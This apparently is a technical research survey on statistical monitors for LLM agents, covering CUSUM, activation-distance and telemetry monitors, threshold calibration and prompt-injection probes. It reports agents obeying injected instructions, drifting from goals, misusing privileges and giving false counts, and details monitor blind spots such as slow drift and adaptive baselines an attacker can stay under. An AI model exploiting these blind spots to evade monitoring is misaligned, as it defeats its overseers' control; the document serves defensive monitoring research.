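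The approximation I ≈ δ²/2 for nearly Gaussian scores fits these data well. The recurrent network's average scores on normal and abnormal tokens differ by 1.64, and the standard deviation on normal tokens is 1.25. That makes δ about 1.31 and I about 0.86, close to the measured 0.78. Halving every score halves both the gap and the standard deviation, so δ stays the same. The alarm level for a given ARL also halves, and the alarm sounds at the same token.

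Itkin tried three ways to raise the rate:

- Recalibrating the scores with a curve that preserves their order raised it by 12%, to 0.87. By the formula, this shortens the delay from 5.9 to 5.3 tokens.
- Penalising variation on faithful tokens during training cut their standard deviation from 1.12 to 0.59, but the gap between the averages shrank with it. The censored delay barely moved, from 55.4 to 54.9 tokens.
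- Adding features that compare the text with five fresh samples from the same model contributed an estimated 0.83 nats of new information, but the retrained detector did not use it. Its censored delay went from 51.3 to 52.6 tokens, within the noise.

By the same reasoning, standardising an activation distance makes its threshold easier to set but does not separate normal from abnormal steps any better. Using a different layer or a better reference set might improve the separation.

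Part of the lost information is in the spread of the features, which hallucination changes more than their averages. The shift in averages accounts for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats. A CUSUM on the change in spread and correlation caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best single-token classifier, but only for texts from open-weight models. An activation distance might also detect such changes, because it squares each deviation, and these squares are larger on average when a coordinate varies more.

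Squared scores lose sensitivity in many dimensions, however, because random variation in all the irrelevant directions raises the threshold. Itkin tested a generalized likelihood ratio that, like a one-class distance, tests for a shift in any direction. It caught 2% of onsets on the raw features. On the 64 numbers in the recurrent detector's own memory (not the language model's hidden state), it caught 22%, compared with 31% for a sum along one direction learned from labels. An activation distance over thousands of coordinates could have the same problem, although correlated coordinates reduce the effective number of directions.

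### One running sum for each type of telemetry

Dubey applied CUSUM to complete agent episodes. The dataset contains 2,823 episodes from three agent frameworks, using Qwen models, Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the failures were injected, meaning the experimenter caused them at a known step, for instance by corrupting a tool result or making the agent loop.

The monitor is one-class, meaning it is trained only on healthy episodes. An echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random connections, summarizes the steps so far. A linear layer, the only part fitted to data, uses that summary to predict the next step's telemetry. The step's score is the size of the prediction error, and scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

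The telemetry has three channels: the text of the step, the uncertainty of its tokens, and data about the action, such as the tool used and the response time. The monitor runs a separate CUSUM on each channel's prediction error and compares the largest of the three sums with the threshold.

Keeping a separate CUSUM for each channel helps when a failure shows up in only one. For example, misbehaviour might raise one of three independent channels with standard normal scores by 1. If the monitor averages the channels first, the average rises by only 0.58 of its standard deviation, and a CUSUM with an ARL of about 940 steps needs 28 steps to detect it. Three separate sums give three chances of a false alarm, so the threshold h has to rise from 5 to 6.1 to keep the same combined ARL, but the affected channel then triggers the alarm after about 12.5 steps. When misbehaviour raises all three channels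 by 1, averaging is better and needs only about 5 steps.

Dubey credits the three separate sums, more than the echo state network, with most of the monitor's advantage. A different recurrent network did even better with the same three sums. But that result comes from simulated telemetry in which Dubey assigned each type of failure to particular channels, which favours a rule that keeps channels separate. The main argument for separate sums was based on a shift confined to the small token-uncertainty channel, but removing that channel from four datasets of real agents left the AUROC unchanged.

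In an activation monitor, the channels could be groups of layers. Min and colleagues merge the distances of all layers into one number per prompt, which suits changes that spread across layers. A separate sum for each group would suit changes confined to a few layers, but nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on agents.

### The steps that remain after the onset

CUSUM needs time to add up evidence, so its advantage should grow with the number of steps between the onset of a failure and the end of the episode. Dubey checked this on 1,002 episodes with injected failures, comparing the echo state monitor with a memoryless Mahalanobis distance computed on the same telemetry. The monitor caught 645 failures, and the Mahalanobis distance caught 429.

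| Steps remaining after the onset | Monitor's detection rate minus the distance's |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | +0.14 |
| 9 or more | +0.40 |

A comparison between two models also suggests that the monitor catches more failures when more steps remain after the onset. On one research task, it caught 57% of failures with a Qwen agent, whose episodes had a median of 8 steps left, and 38% with Gemini, whose episodes had a median of 4. Among episodes with similar numbers of steps left, the rates were nearly equal, at 56% and 53%. On two datasets of short episodes, a variant of the memoryless distance ranked episodes better than the monitor did, with AUROCs of 0.848 against 0.777 and 0.665 against 0.556.

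The pattern fits CUSUM theory, but it doesn't prove that CUSUM causes the advantage, because the two methods use different scores as well as different rules. The monitor scores prediction errors and uses the episode's history even before any summing, while the Mahalanobis distance uses only the current step. Running the same CUSUM on the Mahalanobis distance would separate the two effects and would be the closest telemetry counterpart to CUSUM on activation distances.

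Dubey then applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs collected by other researchers. Without runs shorter than four steps, it holds 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs. The monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of the failures. If the false-alarm rate really was near 5%, flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught about as many.

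Detection can be this poor despite a good AUROC because the highest-scoring healthy runs determine a live alarm's threshold. If one healthy run in twenty outscores nearly all the failures, an alarm set to a 5% false-alarm rate will miss nearly all the failures, even if they outscore most of the other healthy runs. Gao found the same gap with supervised activation probes on agents attacked through tool results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at its 5% threshold, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. The test had required at least 40 such cases, so this result is weak evidence about the true detection rate.

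Short horizons explain much of the AFTraj-2K result. In 61% of the failed runs, the episode ended within three steps of the onset, and neither the monitor nor the memoryless distance caught any of those. Only 53 failures (7%) had nine or more steps left. The monitor caught 51% of these, which account for about 27 of its 37 detections, while the distance caught 17%. The advantage of a method with memory therefore reappears on data that Dubey did not create, but only a small share of the failures continue long enough after the onset to show it.

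A second outside benchmark, ATBench, labels whole runs as safe or unsafe without marking an onset. On its 604 runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of the unsafe ones. It caught about half of the unsafe runs in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. If false statements leave the telemetry looking normal, accumulating scores for longer would hardly help catch them.

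### Slow drift and natural failures

Every monitor that scored the surprise of single steps missed slow goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its task, even though slow drift should suit CUSUM and is Dubey's stated reason for using it. Abrupt changes of goal were much easier to detect, with rates between 66% and 86% on four of five real datasets.

The step score is the likely cause, because a one-step prediction starts from the recent past and so moves along with the drift. Suppose a telemetry value rises by 0.1 at each step and the monitor predicts that it will stay the same. The error is 0.1 at every step, however far the value has moved, and if normal errors are usually larger, the sum keeps returning to zero. A distance from a fixed reference set would instead reflect the whole movement, which is 2.0 after 20 steps. Activation distances may therefore detect slow drift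 better than prediction errors do, if the drift shows in the hidden states and the monitor doesn't update its reference during the episode.

Injected failures may also make CUSUM look better than it would be in ordinary use. A loop or a broken tool disturbs the agent step after step, producing the sustained shift that CUSUM detects best. In 30 episodes without injection, 11 failed. Seven of these stopped without finishing, three contained invented counts, and one mixed in unsupported material. The monitors detected one of the three invented counts and ranked the failures at or below chance, although a change in the agent's sampling settings probably contributed.

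Simple checks can catch some of these failures. A rule that flags runs whose last step is empty or a bare tool call caught all seven silent stops. In a separate comparison, Dubey used the agents' own tool results to recompute the totals they reported. This check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 11 of those runs.

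### CUSUM and the maximum on identical scores

*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) compared aggregation rules fairly by applying them to the same step scores. The scores came from a text classifier run on the messages and tool outputs in agent episodes. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the agent reads. On nine episodes with concentrated attacks and 40 harmless ones, the largest CUSUM value had an AUROC of 0.858 and the highest single score had 0.828. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.033 to 0.100, so the test showed no clear difference between the two rules. Theory predicts this result when an attack produces a brief spike in the scores, but nine attacks may also be too few to detect a real difference.

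CUSUM looked better when mild signals were spread over an episode. Corll measured how much each statistic rose when attack text or harmless text was inserted. The rise in CUSUM separated attacks from harmless insertions with an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.417 for the rise in the maximum. But this result comes from four attack episodes from three tasks, and two of them account for most of the effect. In a third test with other types of action, the classifier scored attack steps no higher than ordinary ones. The attacks added nothing to the CUSUM in any of the three episodes, the AUROC fell to 0.167, and no choice of allowance fixed this.

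*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows that averaging scores before applying CUSUM, which already smooths them, can delay detection. The data are from 100-turn dialogues in which a model tracks a changing budget or stock list, and include no agent episodes or activations. One monitor averaged answer accuracy over 20 turns before applying CUSUM. It caught 6 of 18 planned increases in difficulty with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. It could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A second monitor applied CUSUM to individual turns and caught 14 of 18 with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 Llama dialogues without a change. Şenol designed the second monitor after seeing the first one fail, so its results need to be tested on new data.

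A live monitor can rarely measure accuracy, because doing so requires the correct answers. When Şenol ran the turn-by-turn CUSUM on logical coherence instead, it caught only 5 to 8 of 18 changes, depending on the model. In another condition, GPT-4o-mini kept its whole conversation in context, and its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and repeated answers became more alike, because the model reasoned consistently from a wrong record of the task. An agent's hidden states could likewise look normal while it works from a false belief, and CUSUM would then have no excess distance to add up.

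CUSUM works, but very slowly, when the average score rises after the onset yet stays below the allowance k. *Many Steps into One* (2026) analyses this case, in which the delay grows as a power of the ARL instead of its logarithm. For normal scores with k = 0.5 and a shift of 0.25, the exponent is one half. By Siegmund's approximation, CUSUM needs about 142 steps to detect this shift at an ARL of 938 and about 507 steps at an ARL ten times as long. For a shift of 1, the same increase in ARL adds fewer than five steps. Lowering k to 0.125, the best value for a shift of 0.25, cuts the 142 steps to about 82, which is still longer than many agent episodes.

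## When normal scores change during an episode or between deployments

The run lengths and delays calculated for CUSUM assume that normal scores are independent and have a constant average. Agent episodes probably violate both assumptions. Neighbouring scores are likely to be correlated, and the average may change as the prompt grows or the agent moves from one kind of work to another. Planning, reading a database result and closing a conversation are all normal, but they may lie at different distances from a mean computed over all of them.

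### How activations drift in ordinary text

No published study appears to plot activation distance against step number in healthy agent episodes. The closest measurements are in *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which examined two language models on ordinary documents. It estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, at each position in the text. This dimension rose steadily with position but stayed nearly flat in artificial data with constant statistics. An activation distance that uses a single mean and spread computed from all positions could therefore change with context length in a healthy episode, although the paper did not compute such a distance.

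Drift depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) averages the activations of three open models over each response and projects them onto the main direction that separates the roles a model can play. The projection often moved away from the assistant role over the course of conversations about therapy and philosophy. It stayed stable in coding conversations and sometimes moved back towards the assistant role in writing conversations. An operator who finds no drift in a coding agent can't assume that a counselling agent won't drift either.

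Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) compares a model's output probabilities with those of a reference model given the same conversation, and finds that the divergence does not keep growing with every turn. If activation distances behave the same way, their average in normal episodes would rise early and then settle.

The evidence on correlation between steps is mixed. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. But *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that hidden states fluctuate strongly and rapidly from one token to the next, and concludes that a single state mainly encodes local information. So two prompts that share most of their text could still produce quite different scores. In most chat formats the last prompt token is the same marker at every call, which should remove some of this variation. An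 operator can measure the remaining correlation on healthy episodes.

### A harmless bias in CUSUM and in the maximum

Suppose the reference set contains mostly short episodes, and in longer ones the growing context raises the average normal score from 0 to 0.8 standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 then gains 0.3 per step on average. It would reach h = 5 after 17 steps if the scores didn't vary randomly, and takes about 15 steps on average when they do. The sum climbs as it would for a real anomaly of the same size, even though the agent is behaving normally.

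The table gives the average number of healthy steps before a false alarm. The CUSUM values come from Siegmund's approximation.

| Average normal score | CUSUM, h = 5 | CUSUM, h = 10 | Threshold 3.08 | Threshold 3.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 | 141,000 | 970 | 19,000 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 4,500 | 500 | 8,600 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 125 | 200 | 2,800 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 32 | 88 | 970 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 53 | 500 |

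Once the bias exceeds k, a higher h only postpones the false alarm. Doubling h multiplies the run length by 150 when the scores are centred, but only by about two when they average 0.8. The operator has to correct the baseline or raise k to stop the cumulative sum from climbing, and a higher k slows the detection of small shifts. If the threshold applies to single scores instead, raising it by the size of the bias restores the original run length.

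The maximum is more vulnerable than a CUSUM to a short phase with high scores. Take a 50-step episode in which 49 steps average 0 and the closing step averages 2. The closing step exceeds the alarm threshold of 3.08 in 14% of healthy episodes, which raises the false-alarm rate per episode from 5% to 18%. Raising the threshold to 3.7 brings the rate back to 5%, but the higher threshold applies to all 50 steps, so a bad step with an average score of 4 triggers the alarm 62% of the time instead of 82%. The same closing step adds only about 1.5 to a CUSUM, which is seldom enough to trigger an alarm.

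### Correlation between steps

For scores with standard deviation 1, the sum over w steps has variance

w · (1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/w) ρ_j)

where ρ_j is the correlation between scores j steps apart and j runs from 1 to w − 1. For long sums the bracket approaches T = 1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + …), the integrated autocorrelation time. A long average is then about as noisy as an average of one independent score every T steps.

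Correlation between steps makes false alarms rarer for the maximum but more frequent for CUSUM. In the extreme case used earlier, each score stays unchanged for five steps before the next independent draw, so T is 5. A threshold of 3.08 on the maximum then has one fifth as many separate chances of a false alarm, and its ARL rises from 966 steps to about 4,800. CUSUM adds every high score five times, so its ARL falls from about 940 steps to roughly 50. Raising h to about 17 restores the original ARL, but CUSUM then takes about 35 steps to detect a lasting shift of 1, compared with 10 when scores are independent.

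Itkin measured much stronger correlation in hallucination scores. On faithful text, the scores of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94, and T was about 22 tokens. The predicted delay was 5.9 tokens. Correcting it for long-run correlation divides the information rate by about 22 and raises the predicted delay to about 126 tokens, but the detector took only 11.5.

The correction overshoots because it applies to sums that run for many correlation times, while this detector caught onsets within about half a correlation time. Texts of about 120 tokens could also hardly have produced an average of 126. Neither formula is therefore reliable for short agent episodes.

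The figure of 0.94 also can't serve as an estimate for activation distances. Itkin's score has built-in smoothing, because it comes from a recurrent network with its own memory and several of its input features cover a window of tokens. A distance that the monitor computes from scratch at every step doesn't.

### How much of the activation signal is length

Naagarajan and Streif tested how much the activation distance merely reflects the length of a run. They fitted a line to the 660 τ-bench runs that predicts each run's distance from the logarithm of its transcript length, then ranked the runs by their residuals. The activation distance's performance fell from 0.787 to 0.679, a loss of more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

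The true contribution of length could be larger or smaller. Step count predicts failure better than transcript length does (0.716 versus 0.640), so correcting for steps might remove more. But failing airline agents work longer before they give up, so the correction also removes part of a real difference between failure and success.

Results for the two domains help to separate these explanations.

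| AUROC | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Step count | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Activation distance | 0.783 | 0.794 |

On airline tasks, the activation distance separates failed runs from successful ones barely better than step count does. On retail tasks, the distance separates them just as well, even though failed runs are slightly shorter than successful ones. The retail result is better evidence that hidden states carry information beyond length, although it comes from only 18 successful runs.

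A longer run can have a higher maximum because it has more chances for a high score or because scores rise as the run goes on. These tests don't distinguish the two explanations. Naagarajan and Streif plan to release the score of every step, and plotting the average score of successful runs against step number would show whether scores rise. The plot would cover only short episodes, however, since failed runs in their first 8B collection average about five steps.

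### Outdated and contaminated references

Normal behaviour can also change after the operator has collected the reference set. Naagarajan and Streif simulated this with their airline agent. They built the reference from runs in which the agent always chose the most probable token, then sampled 150 new runs at temperature 0.7, which makes the agent's choices more varied. AUROC was 0.818 on the original runs. On the new runs, it was 0.793 with the old reference and 0.814 with one rebuilt from new successful runs.

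The loss is small, but so was the change, since the model, tools and tasks stayed the same. AUROC also measures only ranking. If a change raises every run's score by one standard deviation, AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms on normally distributed scores will flag 26% of healthy runs. Naagarajan and Streif give no false-alarm rate for this test.

Their test with failed runs in the reference, described above, has the same gap. With 30% failed runs, the activation distance barely changed (0.842 to 0.849), while a monitor that compares whole transcripts fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The transcript monitor fell because each failed run adds its unusual closing text directly to the transcript reference.

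Failed runs in the reference set affect the alarm threshold more than the ranking, because the threshold is a high quantile of the reference scores and failed runs are concentrated among the highest scores. For example, suppose the scores of good and failed runs both have standard deviation 1 and their means differ by 1.1, giving an AUROC of 0.78. If the reference set contains only good runs, a threshold that flags 10% of good runs catches 43% of failures. If 30% of the reference runs are failures, the same procedure sets a higher threshold, which flags 3.7% of good runs and catches 25% of failures.

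### Another model or another temperature

Dubey tested a larger change using telemetry scores, fitting a monitor to healthy runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent and then applying it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. The monitor ranked runs almost at random, with an AUROC of 0.527, and raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, which shows that the old calibration caused the poor result and that the Llama failures were not especially hard to detect. Moving the monitor from the 7B Qwen agent to a 3B one also gave results near chance, but in that case refitting produced an AUROC of only 0.556.

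An activation reference built for one model can't be used with another. Qwen 7B has 3,584 coordinates per hidden state and Llama 8B has 4,096, and even in models of equal width, the same coordinate doesn't represent the same thing. After a small update to one model, the old reference still produces a score, so its errors are easier to overlook.

Matching the reference to the new conditions doesn't always correct a high false-alarm rate. On runs sampled at temperature 0.9, Dubey's monitor flagged 36% of healthy episodes even with a reference from the same temperature. Dubey blames the high temperature, which is plausible because more varied behaviour would make "normal" harder to define. But in another comparison in the same work, the monitor wrongly flagged 16% of 38 healthy runs at temperature 0.9 and 17% of 63 at 0.2, which complicates this explanation. Both rates are uncertain because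 the samples are small.

Changes elsewhere in the environment can also affect a monitor. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the simulated customer, their transcript monitor's performance fell from 0.805 to 0.547, even though they built a new reference for each customer. The performance of activation distance rose slightly, so hidden states were a much steadier signal under this one change.

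### Baselines by step number or phase

The most direct correction gives each phase of the work its own mean and spread:

x_t = (z_t − m_g)/s_g

where g is the phase of step t. In the example with the unusual closing step, subtracting that phase's mean allows the threshold to return to 3.08. A monitor that reads the last prompt token doesn't yet know what the agent will do, so it has to infer the phase from what the agent has just received, such as a customer's message, a tool result or an error.

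Step number is easier to obtain than prompt length, but late steps have few examples. If only four reference episodes reach step 30, the estimated mean for that step has a standard error of 0.5 standard deviations, as large as CUSUM's usual allowance. Those four are also the longest healthy episodes and perhaps involve the hardest tasks. A smooth curve of score against prompt length needs less data, because every step helps to fit it. Prompt length is probably also closer to the cause of the change in scores, since a single tool result can add thousands of tokens.

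Each correction hides some failures. An agent stuck in a loop builds up a long prompt, which raises its scores, and a length correction removes part of that rise. A separate baseline for payments makes a payment look normal even when nobody asked for one. The operator can catch these failures by also checking run length and whether each action is permitted.

### Prediction errors and decorrelated scores

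A monitor can also predict each hidden state from the previous ones and score the error, which removes whatever the new prompt shares with the old one. Lubana and colleagues' method could serve as a basis for this, since it splits each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a new part orthogonal to it. Scores on the new part alone should be less correlated across steps and less sensitive to gradual changes in context.

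But the predictable part may contain the attack. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) break activations into 16,384 features and learn from the data how long each one persists. Most fade within a few tokens, but in a prompt-injection test, the slow features kept the injected instruction detectable over long contexts. A prediction-error score might therefore react when the instruction arrives, then return to normal while the agent carries it out. Dubey's monitor, which scores prediction errors, missed slow goal drift, as described earlier.

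A simpler version works on the scores themselves. If neighbouring scores have correlation ρ and the correlation fades geometrically, then

r_t = (x_t − ρx_{t−1})/√(1 − ρ²)

is uncorrelated with standard deviation 1, so the usual CUSUM formulas apply again. The transformation also changes the shape of the anomaly. With ρ = 0.5, a lasting shift of 1 becomes 1.15 at the onset and 0.58 afterwards. With Itkin's ρ of 0.94, it becomes 2.9 and then 0.18, which is nearly a spike.

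For ρ = 0.5, a CUSUM tuned to the remaining shift of 0.58 needs about 25 steps to detect it at an ARL of 940. Most of the extra delay is unavoidable because correlated scores contain less evidence per step. The operator gets a predictable false-alarm rate, but detection is only slightly faster than with a CUSUM on the original scores and a suitably higher threshold h.

### Separate references and recalibration

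It is unclear how much an operator gains from a separate reference for each domain. Naagarajan and Streif warn that a reference doesn't transfer cleanly between domains, but on their larger collection, a reference from the other domain gave nearly the same AUROC. They attribute an earlier collapse to the tiny retail reference. Splitting a small set of successful runs by domain can therefore do more harm than pooling them. AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 when they cut the reference from 21 runs to five, so a few runs are enough for ranking, but a dependable threshold needs many more.

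The operator should choose the reference based on the agent's assigned task. If the monitor chose it based on the agent's current behaviour, and an attacker redirected a customer-service agent to write code, the monitor would compare that agent with healthy coding runs.

Recalibration has the strongest support of these remedies, because it brought Dubey's monitor back from 0.527 to 0.885. The computation takes 1.7 seconds for that monitor, but collecting trusted runs takes more effort. Dubey requires at least 15 healthy episodes under the exact conditions of use, including temperature and tools, and the new agent has no dependable alarm until they are collected.

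Routine recalibration on recent traffic can also add undetected misbehaviour to the new reference, so that the next monitor scores such behaviour as normal. Keeping the old reference and scoring new healthy runs against both would at least show how far normal scores have moved.

### Baselines that adapt during the episode

Even a good domain reference leaves differences between tasks. If the average score of healthy episodes varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of them average more than 0.5, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 climbs in each. It is tempting to let the monitor learn the level of each episode as it runs:

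m_t = m_{t−1} + β(x_t − m_{t−1})

and to feed the difference x_t − m_{t−1} to the CUSUM.

This baseline adapts to harmful changes as well as harmless ones. If the score rises by g per step, the baseline eventually rises at the same rate, staying g/β below the score. With β = 0.1 and a drift of 0.04 per step, the average difference never exceeds 0.4. This is below k, so the sum has no upward trend, even though the score is 4 standard deviations above normal after 100 steps. Xu and colleagues' prototype moves 30% of the way to the latest average in each round. At that rate, the baseline would hide a drift three times as fast if all the agents drifted together.

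An updating baseline also hides small sustained shifts. After a shift of 1, the difference between the score and the baseline starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% at each step, falling below 0.5 after seven steps. By then the CUSUM has gained only 1.7 on average, well below the threshold of 5. With a fixed baseline, it would detect the same shift in about 10 steps.

Learning the baseline from the first few steps and then freezing it keeps it from following a slow drift. But an estimate from five steps has a standard error of 0.45, and if the agent misbehaves from the start, the baseline is learned from misbehavior. Limiting how far the baseline can move is a better compromise. If it can't rise more than 1 above the reference mean, the drift of 0.04 per step pushes the difference between score and baseline past k at about step 38, and the sum reaches 5 around step 53. The limit should reflect how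 much healthy episodes differ from one another. An attacker who knows the limit can still avoid detection by raising the scores slowly and stopping just below 1.5.

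## Setting a threshold for the whole episode

The thresholds calculated so far assume that normal scores are independent, follow a normal distribution and keep the same average throughout an episode. An operator can drop all three assumptions by counting false alarms on whole normal episodes. The procedure is the same for every aggregation rule:

1. Fix every detail of the rule, such as the window length, the CUSUM allowance and any clipping.
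2. Collect normal episodes that played no part in estimating the means and standard deviations behind the scores.
3. Run the rule on each episode from first step to last with the alarm switched off, and record the highest value the statistic reaches.
4. Choose a threshold that only a small share α of the recorded values exceeds.

A normal episode raises a false alarm exactly when its highest value exceeds the threshold, so the share of normal episodes whose highest value is above the threshold is the episode false-alarm rate. There is no need to derive it from a step rate with the compounding formula. The threshold comes out lower if high scores cluster in a few episodes, because only those episodes have high maxima, and higher if every normal episode contains one odd-looking payment, because every maximum then reflects it. The procedure needs no model of how steps depend on each other, because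 each episode contributes a single number.

Sadhuka and colleagues calibrate verifier scores this way, and Gao does the same for supervised activation probes. Naagarajan and Streif use it for activation distances, setting their threshold at a quantile of the scores of successful runs.

### Which episodes to record

The threshold is valid for episodes that resemble the reference episodes in length, tasks and tools. Short reference episodes give a threshold that is too low for long episodes. Mixing lengths in the reference set corrects the overall false-alarm rate but not the rate for each length. Suppose 80% of normal episodes have 50 steps and 20% have 500, with independent, normally distributed scores. If the threshold on the running maximum is set for a 5% overall false-alarm rate, it stops 1.9% of the short episodes and 17% of the long ones. The operator can set a separate threshold for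 tasks that usually run long, but each threshold needs its own set of normal episodes.

The recorded episodes must also include those that an earlier monitor would have stopped. Suppose a live alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate stops some normal episodes, and the operator leaves them out when recalibrating. The new threshold flags 5% of the remaining episodes as well as those the old one flagged, or 9.75% of all normal episodes. Each further round on the survivors would lower the threshold again. Operators can avoid this by letting a random sample of flagged episodes run to the end under human supervision.

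### How many normal episodes are enough

A high quantile is hard to estimate from few episodes. Let m be the number of recorded normal episodes and δ the accepted risk that the threshold is too low. (In the CUSUM formulas, these letters stood for the mean score and the size of the shift.)

The strictest threshold that the data can supply is the highest of the m recorded values. This threshold is too low only if all m values fall below the level that a share α of normal episodes exceeds. One episode falls below that level with probability 1 − α, and m independent episodes all do so with probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires

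m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, this gives 59 independent normal episodes. A 10% rate needs 29, and a 1% rate needs 299. The first τ-bench collection had 21 successful runs, so the lowest rate an operator could certify with it is about 13%.

Fifty-nine episodes are enough to set a threshold, but it must then be the highest recorded value, which is usually higher than necessary. With more episodes, the operator can use a lower-ranked value and keep the same confidence. The table shows the effect for a running maximum over 50 independent, normally distributed steps, with α and δ both at 5%. The middle columns give medians over possible calibration sets.

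| Normal episodes | Threshold | True false-alarm rate | Threshold in standard deviations | Chance of catching one bad step averaging 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest value | 1.2% | 3.50 | 69% |
| 124 | Third highest | 2.1% | 3.33 | 75% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.1% | 3.22 | 78% |
| Unlimited | Exact quantile | 5.0% | 3.08 | 82% |

The formula counts independent episodes, so repeated runs of one task don't count in full. Gao ran into this problem with a browser agent working in customer-management software. The test set held 2,237 scored steps, but the calibration set held only 23 independent normal task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% false-alarm rate. The protocol therefore set the threshold to infinity. The monitor never raised an alarm, even though its activation scores had an AUROC of 0.874, so its false-alarm rate of zero isn't evidence of its quality.

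### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal risk control needs fewer episodes because it gives a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares it with the high-confidence approach. If k of the m recorded values exceed a threshold, conformal risk control accepts that threshold when

(k + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ α

A new normal episode is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 episodes, so it has the highest value with probability 1/(m + 1). For a 5% rate, m = 19 is enough.

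However, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. When the threshold is the highest score from 19 episodes, the true rate exceeds 5% for 38% of calibration sets, 10% for 14% of them, and 14.6% for 5% of them. A company that calibrates hundreds of separate monitors can expect their rates to average about 5%. An operator with one monitor can't tell whether its rate is above 5%, so the high-confidence threshold is safer if enough episodes are available.

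Sadhuka and colleagues combine the two kinds of guarantee. The false alarm rate of their threshold exceeds α with probability at most δ, so the average rate is at most α + δ. They set α to nine tenths of the permitted total and δ to one tenth. A total of 5% then requires 116 normal episodes.

### Gao's audit of activation probes

Even a correctly calibrated threshold can miss nearly every attack or raise too many false alarms on new tasks. Gao found both problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent in AgentDojo, a test environment in which tool results contain hidden instructions. A supervised probe read the agent's activations at the first model call after it received these instructions and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attack. Gao fixed the models and thresholds in advance and ran the test once.

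The thresholds apply to sets of ten attempts at one case, not to the steps of one episode. An attempt is safe if the agent ignored the attack and unsafe if it obeyed. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt scores above the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does. Some cases have both kinds of attempt and are included in both counts. Of the 82 cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, below the planned minimum of 40.

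| Monitor | AUROC | Attacks caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Attacks caught, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over the prompt | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 | 0% |
| Activation at the last token | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 0% | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| Last-token activation and text | 0.799 | 1 of 38 | 0% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Text only | 0.786 | 2 of 38 | 2.7% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |

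The first AUROC is for single attempts and the others are for whole cases, so it isn't directly comparable to them. The first monitor's threshold at the 5% setting was the second highest of 100 calibration values, and no successful attack scored above it. More calibration episodes might have lowered the threshold slightly but could not have separated the attacks from the highest-scoring safe cases.

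At the 10% setting, three of the monitors raised almost twice as many false alarms as intended. This is unlikely to be chance. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have produced at least this many false alarms only 0.2% of the time. The test cases used different user tasks from the calibration cases, which may have been enough to shift the scores. A confidence level accounts only for random sampling of episodes from one population, so it no longer applies when a deployment involves new tasks or, as Dubey found with telemetry, a new model.

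The overall rate also did not show the large differences between tasks. At the 5% setting, every attack that a monitor caught involved the workplace chat program Slack. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

A threshold calibrated on sets of ten attempts also can't simply carry over to an agent that runs once, or the reverse. When Gao rescored the data using only the first attempt at each case, the monitor combining text and activations had 11.8% false alarms at the 10% setting and caught 9 of 14 attacks. He made this comparison after the main test, and it covers few cases.

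Activation probes did better on single prompts. Monitors that combined activations with text reached an AUROC of 0.957 on high-stakes conversations and 0.935 on predicting refusals. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught 64% of high-stakes conversations and 72% of refusals, with actual false-alarm rates of 0.7% and 2.4%. The 0.7% rate is far below the target, as expected when the threshold is the highest of only 69 calibration values.

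Gao also retrained the refusal monitor specifically for false-alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting cut detection from 72% to 57%. Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can therefore be a mistake, although training it for the intended setting doesn't always help.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

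The methods so far estimate a threshold from recorded episodes, whereas the threshold for an e-process depends only on α. The process starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by a nonnegative factor at every step. On a normal step, this factor must average at most 1, whatever happened on earlier steps.

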